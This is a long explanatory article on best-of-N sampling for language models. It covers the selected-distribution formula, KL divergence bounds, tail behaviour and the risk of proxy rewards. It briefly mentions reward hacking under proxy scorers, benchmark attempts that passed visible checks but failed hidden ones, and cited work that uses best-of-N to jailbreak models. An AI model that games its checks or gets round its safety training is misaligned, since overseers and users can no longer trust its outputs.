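# Best-of-N selection: how picking the highest-reward sample changes a distribution

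## What best-of-N selection is and where it is used

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better outputs from a generative model without retraining it. The method draws N candidate outputs for the same prompt, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. Some papers write n or K instead of N. Most work on the method concerns large language models, but it applies to any distribution whose samples can be scored.

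### The procedure

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write out the whole algorithm in three lines:

1. Draw N candidates independently from the model, all for the same prompt.
2. Query a scoring function for a number for each candidate.
3. Return the candidate with the highest number.

Best-of-N generates each candidate independently, without using the earlier attempts. This distinguishes it from methods in which a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it.

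Suppose someone asks a language model for a short program that reads dates in different formats, and has three tests to check the program. The model picks its words partly at random, so making the same request twice will usually give two different programs. With N = 8, the person makes the request eight times, runs the three tests on all eight programs and keeps the one that passes the most.

### The basic concepts

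Writing about the method often uses a few terms from probability, which a simpler version of the same example can illustrate. In this version, the model can write only three programs, A, B and C, and the person draws two candidates.

| Program | Tests passed | Probability in one draw | Rank u | Probability of return, N = 2 | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
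| B | 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 1.3 |
| C | 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 1.8 |

The *proposal distribution* is the distribution the candidates are drawn from, here with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Papers on language models often call it the reference policy or base policy. The *reward oracle* is anything that returns a number for a candidate, here the test run. It may be inaccurate, so the name can mislead, because some papers reserve "oracle" for a perfect selector that works with hindsight.

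The *cumulative distribution function* gives the probability that a new draw from the proposal scores at or below a given score. A candidate's *rank*, u, is the value of this function at the candidate's own score. Program B has rank 0.8 because four in five draws pass two tests or fewer. Best-of-N uses scores only to order candidates, so doubling every score in the table would not change the ranks or the selection.

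An *order statistic* is the value at a given position in a sorted sample. If one of two draws passes one test and the other passes three, the sorted sample is 1, 3, and best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest value, 3.

Simple counting now gives the *selected distribution*, the distribution of the candidate that comes back. The person ends up with A only if both draws are A, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. They end up with C unless both draws miss it, so with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. B takes the remaining 0.39. (A general formula covers any N and any set of outputs.)

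The *density ratio* is an output's probability under one distribution divided by its probability under another. C is 1.8 times as likely after selection as before it, and A is half as likely. The *KL divergence* is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, weighted by each output's probability under the new distribution. A value of zero would mean that selection had not changed the distribution. For the table, the KL divergence is about 0.14 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

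The *win rate* is the probability that a selected sample beats a fresh draw from the proposal, with ties counting as half. Here it is 0.64, compared with 0.5 for an unselected sample.

### Origin

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites two OpenAI papers for the method. The earlier one is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues wanted language models to write good short summaries of Reddit posts. No program can measure whether a summary is good, so they showed people pairs of summaries, asked which was better, and used the answers to train a *reward model*, a language model altered to output a single number.

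The usual way to turn choices into numerical rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If the rewards of two answers differ by d, then under the model the probability that a person prefers the answer with the higher reward is 1/(1 + exp(−d)). A difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change the fit, and a single reward has no meaning on its own.

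Stiennon and colleagues trained their main summariser with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to raise the reward. They used best-of-N to study how quality changes as a given score is optimised more strongly, because raising N is an easy way to increase the optimisation. They selected summaries using their reward models and ROUGE, an older automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, and had people judge the results. Quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level under ROUGE than under any of the reward models.

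In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer long-form questions using a text-based web browser. They then drew 4, 16 or 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model ranked highest. This requires no additional training but uses more computation when answering. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its unselected answers 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, people preferred its answers to the same unselected answers 58% of the time. The comparison is uneven because best-of-64 uses 64 browsing sessions per question. Nakano and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the result, since the model can visit many more websites over many attempts and the reward model can judge what it found afterwards.

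Some papers still call best-of-N selection "rejection sampling". Statisticians use that term for a different procedure, which samples exactly from a target distribution fixed in advance.

### Exact oracles and proxies

In the dates example, the person wants a program that works but selects by the number of tests passed. Whether the two coincide depends on the tests. The *true reward* is the quality one wants, and a *proxy reward* is a score that stands in for it. An oracle is exact when its score is the true reward, as with a proof checker applied to a formal proof or a test suite that only correct programs can pass. A reward model trained on pairwise choices is a proxy, however well it has learned.

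With an exact oracle, drawing another candidate can't lower the quality of the answer kept, because the new candidate replaces the current best only if it is better. With a proxy, quality can fall, because the new candidate replaces the current best whenever it scores higher. It may score higher because it is better or because the scorer has made a larger error in its favour, and drawing more candidates gives both more chances to occur. Huang and colleagues locate the danger in the tail of the distribution, where a few rare candidates are badly overrated by the reward model. A large sample will include some of these, and selection will pick them. Past some N, the true reward can start to fall while the proxy reward still rises, which is called overoptimisation or reward hacking.

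Response quality can fall as N grows, but it does not always. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models apply written rules to cases, contrasts a perfect selector, which cannot do worse with more candidates, with a learned scorer, which can select a bad response because it gave that response a higher score. Results with the benchmark's own reward model still improved as N grew, but this finding covers one scorer on one set of responses, and best-of-N selection does not guarantee it.

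A reward model can err by favouring longer text, as the summarisation work shows. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit also shortened the summary, their larger reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for a separate group of human judges. Selecting from many candidates with a reward model that has this bias will tend to return long summaries, including some that are long but not good.

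Test suites can be proxies too. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, separates the checks that are visible during the work from hidden ones that decide the final score. Of 896 software attempts, 134 passed every visible check and scored zero on the hidden ones. The average final score was 25.8 points for a random attempt, 32.2 for the best of eight by visible score, and 38.0 for the best of eight by final score. Selecting on the visible score therefore achieved about half of the possible improvement.

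Best-of-N can fail because none of the N candidates is good or because the scorer passes over a good one. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) separate these failures by writing the success rate as the probability that at least one candidate is correct times the probability of submitting a correct one given that it exists. They then compared selectors on a fixed set of candidates, three programs written by each of five inexpensive models for each of 100 competition problems. Choosing by the example tests that came with each problem gave 453 correct submissions out of 500, while having the same model read its three programs and name the best gave 376.

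Those totals understate how well the model judge chose. In many cases it returned no usable choice, and submitting the first available program in those cases recovered 61 submissions. That leaves a gap of 16 between running tests and asking a model. On mathematics problems, which had no tests, the judge with this fallback got 186 of 292 right, and a plain majority vote among the three answers got 182.

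A scorer's average accuracy is also a poor guide to how useful it is for selection, because best-of-N compares candidates for one prompt at a time. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four responses, the best of which has a quality of 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is effectively random and the expected quality is about 0.74, even if the judge is right that all four are good.

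### Present uses

The simplest use of best-of-N selection is choosing an answer at run time. In its September 2025 announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported two results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Single attempts solved 77.2% of the problems, averaged over ten trials, and a "high compute" version solved 82.0%. For the higher score, Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the tests visible in the repository, and used an internal scoring model to pick the best of the rest. Anthropic mentions "additional complexity" besides the parallel sampling and does not state N, so selection may not account for all of the 4.8-point gain. The 82.0% is also not directly comparable with another model's single-attempt score, because it measures the model together with a selector.

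Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using a learned scoring model and computation equivalent to 256 samples. The deployed model did not offer this parallel sampling. The post also plots results for majority voting and pass@N, which are easy to confuse with best-of-N. Majority voting returns the most common answer and needs no scorer. Pass@N counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts succeeds. Best-of-N would match pass@N if its scorer were perfect, so no real selector can do better on the same attempts.

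Sometimes the model that writes the candidates also scores them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek to write and grade mathematical proofs. For each of a set of problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, they ran 32 independent attempts, each with rounds of revision, and kept the proof the model graded highest. The selected proofs scored well above the average attempt, but those scores came from the project's own verifier, the same kind of scorer that supplied the reward during training, so they are weaker evidence than human grades would be. For the competition results, mathematicians assessed the top-scoring proofs from a larger search and credited the system with five of the six problems of the 2025 Olympiad.

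Developers also use best-of-N to make training data. They draw many answers to each prompt, keep the best and fine-tune a model on those, so that a single answer from the tuned model comes closer to a best-of-N answer. According to Beirami and colleagues, Meta used best-of-N outputs this way for Llama 2. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) describes a more specialised selection rule, in a system that predicts which item a user will want next. The system samples several written rationales for each training case, scores each by how much it helps to predict the right item, and keeps the top one only if it does better than no rationale. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends training a second model on randomly chosen answers as a control. If the model trained on reward-selected answers does not beat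 the control, the reward model or the sampled answers are not supplying a useful signal.

Researchers also use best-of-N as a baseline. It has one setting, N, and requires no training run, so there is little reason to use a more complex method that doesn't beat it. Many complex methods don't. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-N achieved a better win rate than reinforcement learning at a given KL divergence. They also cite work that uses best-of-N for jailbreaking, which means getting answers from a model that its safety training should prevent.

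Best-of-N selection doesn't change the model that generates the candidates, unless someone later trains it on the selected samples. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 has the higher reward. If we draw ten outputs and keep the best, we get a 0 only if all ten were 0, which happens about once in a thousand tries. A single output from the same model is still 0 half the time.

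## Computing the distribution of the selected sample

The counting in the 0-or-1 example also works for any N and any set of outputs. It requires each output's rank and the probability that a draw scores strictly lower than that output.

### The formula

We assume for now that no two outputs have the same score. The rank of an output y, written F(y), is the probability that one draw from the proposal scores no higher than y. We write F⁻(y) for the probability that one draw scores strictly lower than y. Because there are no ties, F(y) − F⁻(y) is the probability of drawing y in one draw.

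Best-of-N returns y when no candidate scores above y and at least one candidate is y. The draws are independent, so all N score no higher than y with probability F(y)^N. This includes the cases in which every candidate scores strictly lower and y never came up, which have probability F⁻(y)^N. Subtracting them leaves:

selected probability of y = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

For program B in the earlier test-suite example, with N = 2, this probability is 0.8² − 0.5² = 0.39, which matches the direct count.

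Beirami and colleagues derive the formula by laying the outputs side by side on a line from 0 to 1, in order of increasing score, and giving each a segment as long as its probability. Drawing from the proposal is equivalent to picking a uniformly random point on the line and returning the output whose segment contains it. Best-of-N picks N points and returns the output whose segment contains the rightmost one. All N points fall below u with probability u^N, and y's segment runs from F⁻(y) to F(y), so the rightmost point lands there with probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

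If the rewards vary continuously, each segment shrinks to a point, and the useful quantity is the density ratio. At rank u, it equals the slope of u^N, which is N·u^(N−1). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gets the same result by symmetry. If a draw has rank u, the other N − 1 all score lower with probability u^(N−1), and the factor of N appears because any of the N draws could be the winner.

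With N = 16, an output at the top of the ranking becomes 16 times as likely as before, while one in the middle, at u = 0.5, becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The ratio passes 1 at a rank of about 0.83, so selection makes roughly the top 17% of outputs more likely and the rest less likely. With N = 4, the top 37% become more likely, and with N = 100, the top 4.5% do.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has five possible responses, A to E, and the model usually writes the low-scoring ones. The last three columns give the probability that best-of-N returns each response.

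| Response | Reward | Probability in one draw | Rank u | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.0256 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| B | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.2145 | 0.0033 | 0.0000 |
| C | 3 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.4160 | 0.1820 | 0.0000 |
| D | 4 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.3045 | 0.6662 | 0.3660 |
| E | 5 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.0394 | 0.1485 | 0.6340 |

For response D with N = 4, the probability of selection is 0.99⁴ − 0.90⁴ = 0.9606 − 0.6561 = 0.3045. The zeros are rounded, so at N = 16, best-of-N still selects response A about once in 2.3 million runs.

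The most likely result is C at N = 4, D at N = 16 and E at N = 100. D's probability rises to 0.706 at N = 25 and then falls, because a larger sample more often contains E as well. Every response except the highest scorer loses probability in the end, however good it is. (Whether E really is the best response depends on the scorer, and the formula has nothing to do with that.)

### Limits on the shift

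The density ratio can never exceed N. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, write it in a form that makes this easy to see. Dividing F^N − (F⁻)^N by F − F⁻ gives a sum of N terms:

F^(N−1) + F^(N−2)·F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(N−1)

Each term is a product of probabilities, so none is larger than 1. For E at N = 4, the terms 1, 0.99, 0.9801 and 0.9703 add up to 3.94, so E is 3.94 times as likely after selection as before, just under the limit of 4.

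Best-of-N cannot return an output that the proposal cannot produce, because F and F⁻ are then equal. A language model gives almost any string some tiny probability, so in practice the limit N usually matters more. If a correct proof has a probability of one in a million, best-of-1,000 returns it with probability at most one in a thousand, even with a perfect scorer.

If an event, such as "the response is correct", has probability p in one draw, all N draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so it occurs in at least one draw with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses the approximation 1 − exp(−Np), which is close when p is small. Taking N = 1/p gives about a 63% chance of success. A 95% chance takes about three times as many draws, or 299 for E, where p = 0.01.

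This is the pass@N probability, which can be higher than the probability that best-of-N returns a suitable candidate. The two probabilities are equal for E, because no other candidate scores higher. D appears among 100 candidates with probability 0.9999, but best-of-100 returns it with probability 0.366.

Only the order of the scores matters, so any transformation that preserves the strict order leaves every selected probability unchanged. For example, replacing E's reward of 5 with 50 changes nothing. A transformation that merges scores, such as rounding, can change these probabilities because it creates ties.

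### Tied scores

Ties are common when the scorer counts passed tests or gives marks out of ten. The formula still gives the total probability for each group of outputs with the same score, but a tie-breaking rule has to divide that total among them.

Suppose D and E both have a reward of 4. The probability that one of them is selected is 1 − 0.9^N, which is practically 1 at N = 100. If the procedure picks at random among the tied candidates, D and E split this probability nine to one, as in the original distribution, and E is selected 10% of the time. If the rule always prefers E, for instance because it is shorter, E is selected 63.4% of the time. If the rule always prefers D, the probability of selecting E falls to about 0.00005. A description of an experiment that omits the tie rule can therefore leave out the main factor in the result.

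Returning the first of the tied candidates, as many programs do by default, gives the same distribution as choosing among them at random, because the order of independent draws carries no information about their content. This equivalence does not hold for breaking ties by length or alphabetical order.

Breaking ties at random also keeps the mathematics simple. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives each tied candidate a random rank between F⁻ and F, and proves that the resulting ranks are uniform between 0 and 1, just as they are without ties. The argument with N points on a line therefore still works. All outputs in a tied group have the same density ratio. If every response gets the same score, that ratio is 1 for every N.

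A scorer can also give the same response different scores on different occasions, as a language model judge often does. The density ratio for that response is then the average of N·u^(N−1) over the scores it might receive, and this average also can't exceed N.

### Estimating the distribution from samples

Companies that sell access to a model often return its text without the text's probability, which would normally make a density ratio impossible to compute. Schweisthal and colleagues avoid this problem because F and F⁻ are only probabilities that one score is lower than another. Anyone who can draw more responses to the same prompt can estimate both by counting.

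Raising an estimated rank to the power N gives a biased answer, so it is better to count subsets. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a method that draws one pool of samples, considers every possible subset of size N, and weights each sample by the fraction of subsets in which it scores highest. Suppose the pool has ten responses with different scores, and N is 4. There are 210 subsets of four. The top response wins in all 84 subsets that include it, so its weight is 84/210, or 0.40. The second wins in 56 and the third in 35. The bottom three never win, because a response must outscore three others to win, and each of these outscores at most two.

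The same pool can be reused for every N up to its size. The estimates become poor as N approaches that size, because nearly all the weight then falls on one or two responses. The pool also provides no information about rare responses that weren't drawn.

If the same response appears several times in a subset, Schweisthal and colleagues divide its win equally among the copies. Otherwise, each copy would get credit for the whole win.

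### The reward of the winner

The same argument gives the distribution of the winning reward. The best of N rewards is at most t exactly when all N are at most t, so the winning reward's cumulative distribution function is the proposal's raised to the power N. At N = 16, the median winning reward is at the proposal's 95.8th percentile, because 0.958^16 is about one half. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the winning reward is at least as high as the proposal's at every percentile, so the improvement does not come from a few lucky runs raising the average.

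How much selection raises the mean reward depends on the shape of the reward distribution. In the five-response example, the mean reward is 2.01 for a single draw, 3.12 at N = 4, 3.96 at N = 16 and 4.63 at N = 100. The next table gives the mean reward of the selected sample for four continuous distributions. Their units differ, so the useful comparison is how each row grows from left to right.

| Reward distribution | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
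|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Normal, in standard deviations above the mean | 0 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 1 | 2.08 | 3.38 | 5.19 | 7.49 |
| Pareto with index 2 | 2 | 3.66 | 7.15 | 17.7 | 56.1 |

The uniform row is N/(N + 1) because N random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into N + 1 gaps of equal average length, and only one of those gaps is beyond the rightmost point.

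The exponential row is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. If N light bulbs have lifetimes that follow this distribution, the sum is the average time until the last one fails. A bulb that still works has the same distribution of remaining lifetime as a new one. On average, the first failure therefore comes after 1/N, the second comes 1/(N − 1) later, and so on until the last bulb, which lasts 1 longer than the one before it. For large N the total is close to ln N + 0.58.

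If rewards follow a Pareto distribution with index a, the probability of a reward above r is r^(−a) for r ≥ 1. If a > 1, the mean reward of the best of N samples grows as N^(1/a). With a = 2, quadrupling N roughly doubles this mean.

The expected maximum of N normal draws has no simple exact formula. A table from the University of Washington gives the values for N = 4 and 16, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* has a lookup table up to 200. For N = 1,000, the value is 3.24, half the expected distance between the highest and lowest draws, which SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data* gives as 6.4829. For other sizes, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected maximum as (0.2069·ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴, for N from 2 to 100 million.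 This gives 4.87 at one million, so going from a thousand draws to a million adds only about 1.6 standard deviations. The paper's companion formula gives the winning reward a standard deviation of 0.70 at N = 4 and 0.43 at N = 100, so the result of a single run becomes somewhat more predictable as N grows.

### Why the tail decides what a larger N gains

Suppose two reward distributions differ only in their top 1%. With N = 16, there is an 85% chance that no candidate comes from the top 1%, in which case the two distributions give the same result. With N = 100, the selected sample comes from the top 1% in 63% of runs. With N = 1,000, it almost always does, and the other 99% of the distribution hardly affects the result.

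In the five-response example, raising E's reward from 5 to 50 increases the mean for a single draw only from 2.01 to 2.46, but increases the mean at N = 100 from 4.63 to 33.2. The probability of returning E is the same with either reward, because selection depends only on the order of the rewards. How much the average reward rises with N depends on the size of the top rewards.

Mroueh uses a result by Alfréd Rényi to put all continuous rewards on one scale, converting each rank u to −ln(1 − u). Responses at the edge of the top 10%, 1% and 0.1% get 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9 respectively. The converted values follow the exponential distribution whatever the original reward, so increasing N tenfold raises the winner's value by about 2.3 on average. The original reward is an increasing function of the converted value. If this function flattens out, as it does for uniform rewards, the extra 2.3 adds very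 little reward. For exponential rewards it adds 2.3 every time, and for Pareto rewards it multiplies the reward by a constant factor.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a bound for the cases in between. If the probability of a reward above r falls at least as fast as exp(−r^θ), up to constants, the gain from best-of-N grows no faster than (ln N)^(1/θ). Normal rewards have θ = 2, which gives the square root of ln N, and exponential rewards have θ = 1, which gives ln N.

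Extreme value theory describes the whole distribution of the maximum, as well as its mean. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) states the central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. Shift and rescale the maximum of N draws by suitable constants for each N. If the result settles down to a proper distribution as N grows, that distribution must be one of three:

- Gumbel, with cumulative distribution function exp(−e^(−x)). Yano and colleagues place light-tailed rewards here, such as normal ones.
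- Fréchet, with exp(−x^(−α)) for positive x. Heavy-tailed rewards such as Pareto ones lead here.
- Weibull, with exp(−(−x)^α) for negative x. This covers rewards that approach a maximum continuously, such as uniform or beta ones.

If rewards are exponentially distributed with mean 1, the best of N is below ln N + x with probability (1 − e^(−x)/N)^N, which tends to exp(−e^(−x)) as N grows. Scores with a maximum that the model sometimes reaches don't fit any of the three extreme-value distributions. For example, in a pass-or-fail test where each sample passes with probability p, the best of N passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

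Sources disagree on how large N must be for these approximations to be usable. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) simulated 10,000 maxima of normal draws at several sample sizes and found a close match to the Gumbel distribution from N = 32. Yano and colleagues report an average error of about 3–4% at that size. SAS warns against using the formulas for small and moderate samples and does not consider them very close even at N = 1,000. Accuracy depends heavily on the formula. For normal rewards at N = 1,000, the true value is 3.24. The common approximation √(2 ln N) gives 3.72, about 15% too high, while the version with two correction terms gives 3.27. The simpler formula is adequate for showing that returns diminish, but a table is just as easy to use and more accurate.

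Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, examined 5,000 reward-model scores for each of two partial answers that a small Llama model had written to a competition mathematics problem. The main body of each distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. They therefore fit a normal curve to only the highest scores in a modest sample and predict the mean winning reward as μ + σ·E(N), where E(N) is the figure in the normal row above. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the fitted curve, which can differ from those of all the rewards.

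This method's weakness is extrapolation. A hundred samples contain little evidence about the top thousandth of the distribution, which is what matters at N = 1,000. Li and colleagues prove that the error is small if the tail is normal, but no theorem can establish that the tail is normal for a new reward model.

### Differences between prompts

The formulas in this section apply to one prompt at a time. As *AdaBoN* (2025) points out, the reward distribution varies by prompt, but standard best-of-N uses the same N for all of them. The same N can therefore shift the outputs a lot on one prompt and very little on another.

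A model might answer a factual question one way 97% of the time and another way 3% of the time. If the common answer scores higher, best-of-16 returns it almost always, but its density ratio is only 1.03. An output with probability p has a density ratio of at most 1/p, because its new probability can't exceed 1. If the rare answer scores higher, best-of-16 raises its probability from 3% to 39%, a ratio of almost 13. The size of the shift therefore depends on whether the common answer scores higher, as well as on how narrow the proposal is.

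If a request for a story has a thousand equally likely responses, best-of-16 makes the top response 15.9 times as likely and raises the combined probability of the top tenth from 10% to 81%. The selected distribution is close to the continuous formula here because the sixteen candidates are usually all different. According to Beirami and colleagues, the continuous formula is a good approximation if no response has a probability above δ and N²δ is much smaller than 1. For the thousand stories, N²δ is 0.256 at N = 16, so the approximation is fair, and it gets worse as N grows and repeats become common. In the example with responses A to E, even two draws are identical 30% of the time.

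The spread of rewards also differs between prompts. If rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 0.2 on one prompt and 2 on another, best-of-16 raises the mean by 0.35 on the first and 3.5 on the second. The shape of the tail can vary too. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates this shape separately for each prompt, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The paper uses "heavy tail" unusually, to mean that many responses to a prompt score close to the maximum. On such a prompt, a few draws are enough to get near the top score and further draws add little to the reward, the opposite of what happens with a Pareto distribution.

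Averaging over prompts before applying a formula can give badly wrong answers. Suppose the model answers correctly half the time on half of the prompts, and once in a thousand tries on the rest. Its average success rate is about 25%, so with N = 16 the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N predicts a correct candidate on 99% of prompts. The true figure is 51%, because sixteen draws almost always include a correct answer on the easy prompts but do so less than 2% of the time on the hard ones.

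## Measuring how far selection has moved the distribution

A density ratio describes how selection changes the probability of one output. Most papers on best-of-N summarize the change to the whole distribution in a single number, the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the outputs that selection returns.

### The KL formula

When rewards are continuous and no two outputs tie, selection makes an output of rank u N·u^(N−1) times as likely. The logarithm of this ratio is log N + (N − 1)·log u, using natural logarithms. The ranks of the returned outputs have density N·u^(N−1), so the KL divergence is

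∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · [log N + (N − 1)·log u] du = log N − (N − 1)/N

The first term in the brackets is a constant, so we only need the average of log u, which is −1/N. We can find this average without calculus by using the light bulbs from the previous section. For a random rank, −log u follows the exponential distribution with mean 1, like the lifetime of a bulb. The highest of N ranks has the lowest −log u, which corresponds to the time when the first of N bulbs fails, and that time is 1/N on average.

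The formula gives 0 for N = 1, 0.19 nats for N = 2, 1.84 for N = 16 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. For large N it is close to log N − 1, so each doubling of N adds about 0.69 nats. It doesn't depend on the model, the prompt or the reward, because ranks are uniform whatever the reward. Many researchers have therefore plotted reward against KL divergence for best-of-N without estimating the divergence. For example, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses the formula as an equality to measure how strongly best-of-N has optimised a reward model.

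Mroueh proves that the equality holds if every output has a different reward and the reward's cumulative distribution function is continuous and strictly increasing. Text doesn't meet this condition because language model outputs are discrete and some have substantial probability.

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues proved that for discrete outputs the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, and that the true value can be far lower. The line of segments from the previous section shows why. The formula gives the exact KL divergence for the position of the rightmost of the N random points, but the user sees only which segment that point landed in. Discarding information can't increase a KL divergence (the data-processing inequality), so the divergence between the output distributions is at most the formula's value. Mroueh gives a similar proof that also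 covers tied rewards.

The counterexample from Beirami and colleagues is their 0-or-1 model from earlier. Best-of-N returns 0 with probability 1/2^N, and the true divergence is

log 2 − h(1/2^N), where h(x) = −x·log x − (1 − x)·log(1 − x)

With N = 10, the true divergence is 0.685 nats, but the formula gives 1.40. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.693, which is the divergence of a model that always outputs 1. The formula's value grows without bound as N increases, so its error does too.

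If the top-scoring output has a probability p above zero, its density ratio can't exceed 1/p. No other output has a higher ratio, so the KL divergence can't exceed log(1/p). For the five responses A to E, the top response has a probability of 0.01, so the ceiling is 4.61 nats.

| N | Exact KL for A to E | Formula | Average of the estimator described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
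| 16 | 1.70 | 1.84 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 3.14 | 3.62 | 3.16 |

The formula is 8% too high at N = 4 and 15% too high at N = 100.

Beirami and colleagues also bound the error. It is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability that two draws from the proposal are identical, so the formula is accurate if no output has a probability above δ and N²δ is much smaller than 1. The bound is very loose. For the thousand equally likely stories with N = 16, it is 0.48 nats, while the actual error is about 0.00001. A more practical check is to multiply N by the proposal probability of the selected response. The formula is usually accurate if the result is far below 1 and badly wrong if it is far above 1.

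Between these extremes, the true divergence can rise in steps, while the formula rises smoothly. One of the paper's examples has five outputs, where the best has a probability of one in ten thousand and the other four share the rest equally. As N grows, selection soon returns the best of the four common outputs almost every time, and the divergence levels off near log 4, or 1.39 nats. It climbs again only when N approaches ten thousand and the rare output starts to appear among the samples, and it eventually reaches 9.2 nats.

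The error also occurs with real models. The paper tests Google's Gemma 9B on a few prompts, using the response's likelihood as the reward in one experiment and brevity in another. For prompts whose answers vary little, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at N of about 20. The prompts were hand-picked, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

Studies that used the formula overestimated the KL divergence of best-of-N, so the method's real trade-off between reward and KL divergence is at least as good as they reported.

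### Estimating the true divergence

Computing the exact divergence requires the probability and rank of every possible output, which nobody has for a language model. The estimator that Beirami and colleagues propose needs only ε, the proposal's probability for the response that best-of-N returned:

(1 − ε)^N · [log N + (N − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N] + [1 − (1 − ε)^N] · log([1 − (1 − ε)^N]/ε)

This formula gives the exact KL divergence for a simplified proposal in which the returned response has the highest score and lower-scoring responses are distributed continuously. The first term covers runs in which no draw produces the top response, and the second covers runs in which at least one does. When Nε is very small, the divergence is close to log N − (N − 1)/N. When Nε is large, it is close to log(1/ε), the maximum for a response with probability ε.

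The estimate varies from run to run, so users should average it over several. For responses A to E at N = 100, it is 2.41 nats when D is selected and 3.59 when E is. The average, 3.16, is close to the exact 3.14. Each estimate lies between zero and the value from the original formula. The average is conjectured never to be below the true divergence. This is unproven, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases.

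### Other measures of the shift

This table gives several measures for continuous rewards. With discrete outputs or ties, all of them except the count of bits become upper bounds.

| Measure | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, in nats | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.62 |
| Win rate, N/(N + 1) | 0.800 | 0.941 | 0.990 |
| Bits of selection, log₂ N | 2 | 4 | 6.6 |
| Chi-squared divergence, N²/(2N − 1) − 1 | 1.29 | 7.26 | 49.3 |
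| Total variation distance | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

KL divergence helps predict how much a shift can raise the mean reward. Mroueh shows that if the proposal's rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method can raise the mean reward by more than σ·√(2·KL). For normal rewards, best-of-N comes close to this limit. At N = 16, the limit is 1.92 standard deviations and the gain is 1.77. At N = 1,000, the limit is 3.44 and the gain is 3.24. This is one reason papers often plot reward against the square root of the KL divergence.

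The *win rate* is easier to interpret and doesn't depend on the units of the reward. Without ties it is N/(N + 1), because the fresh draw and the N candidates all come from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to be the best of the N + 1, so the fresh draw beats the selected sample once in N + 1 times. Ties can only lower the win rate. For A to E it is 0.783, 0.925 and 0.977 at the three sizes, and it can never pass 0.995, because even when the selected sample is E, the fresh draw is also E one time in a hundred.

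The win rate's main weakness is that it barely changes once N is large. It also relies on the same scorer used for selection, so it is a poor measure of quality when that scorer is a proxy. At N = 64 the win rate can be as high as 98.5%, but people preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to its unselected ones only 68% of the time.

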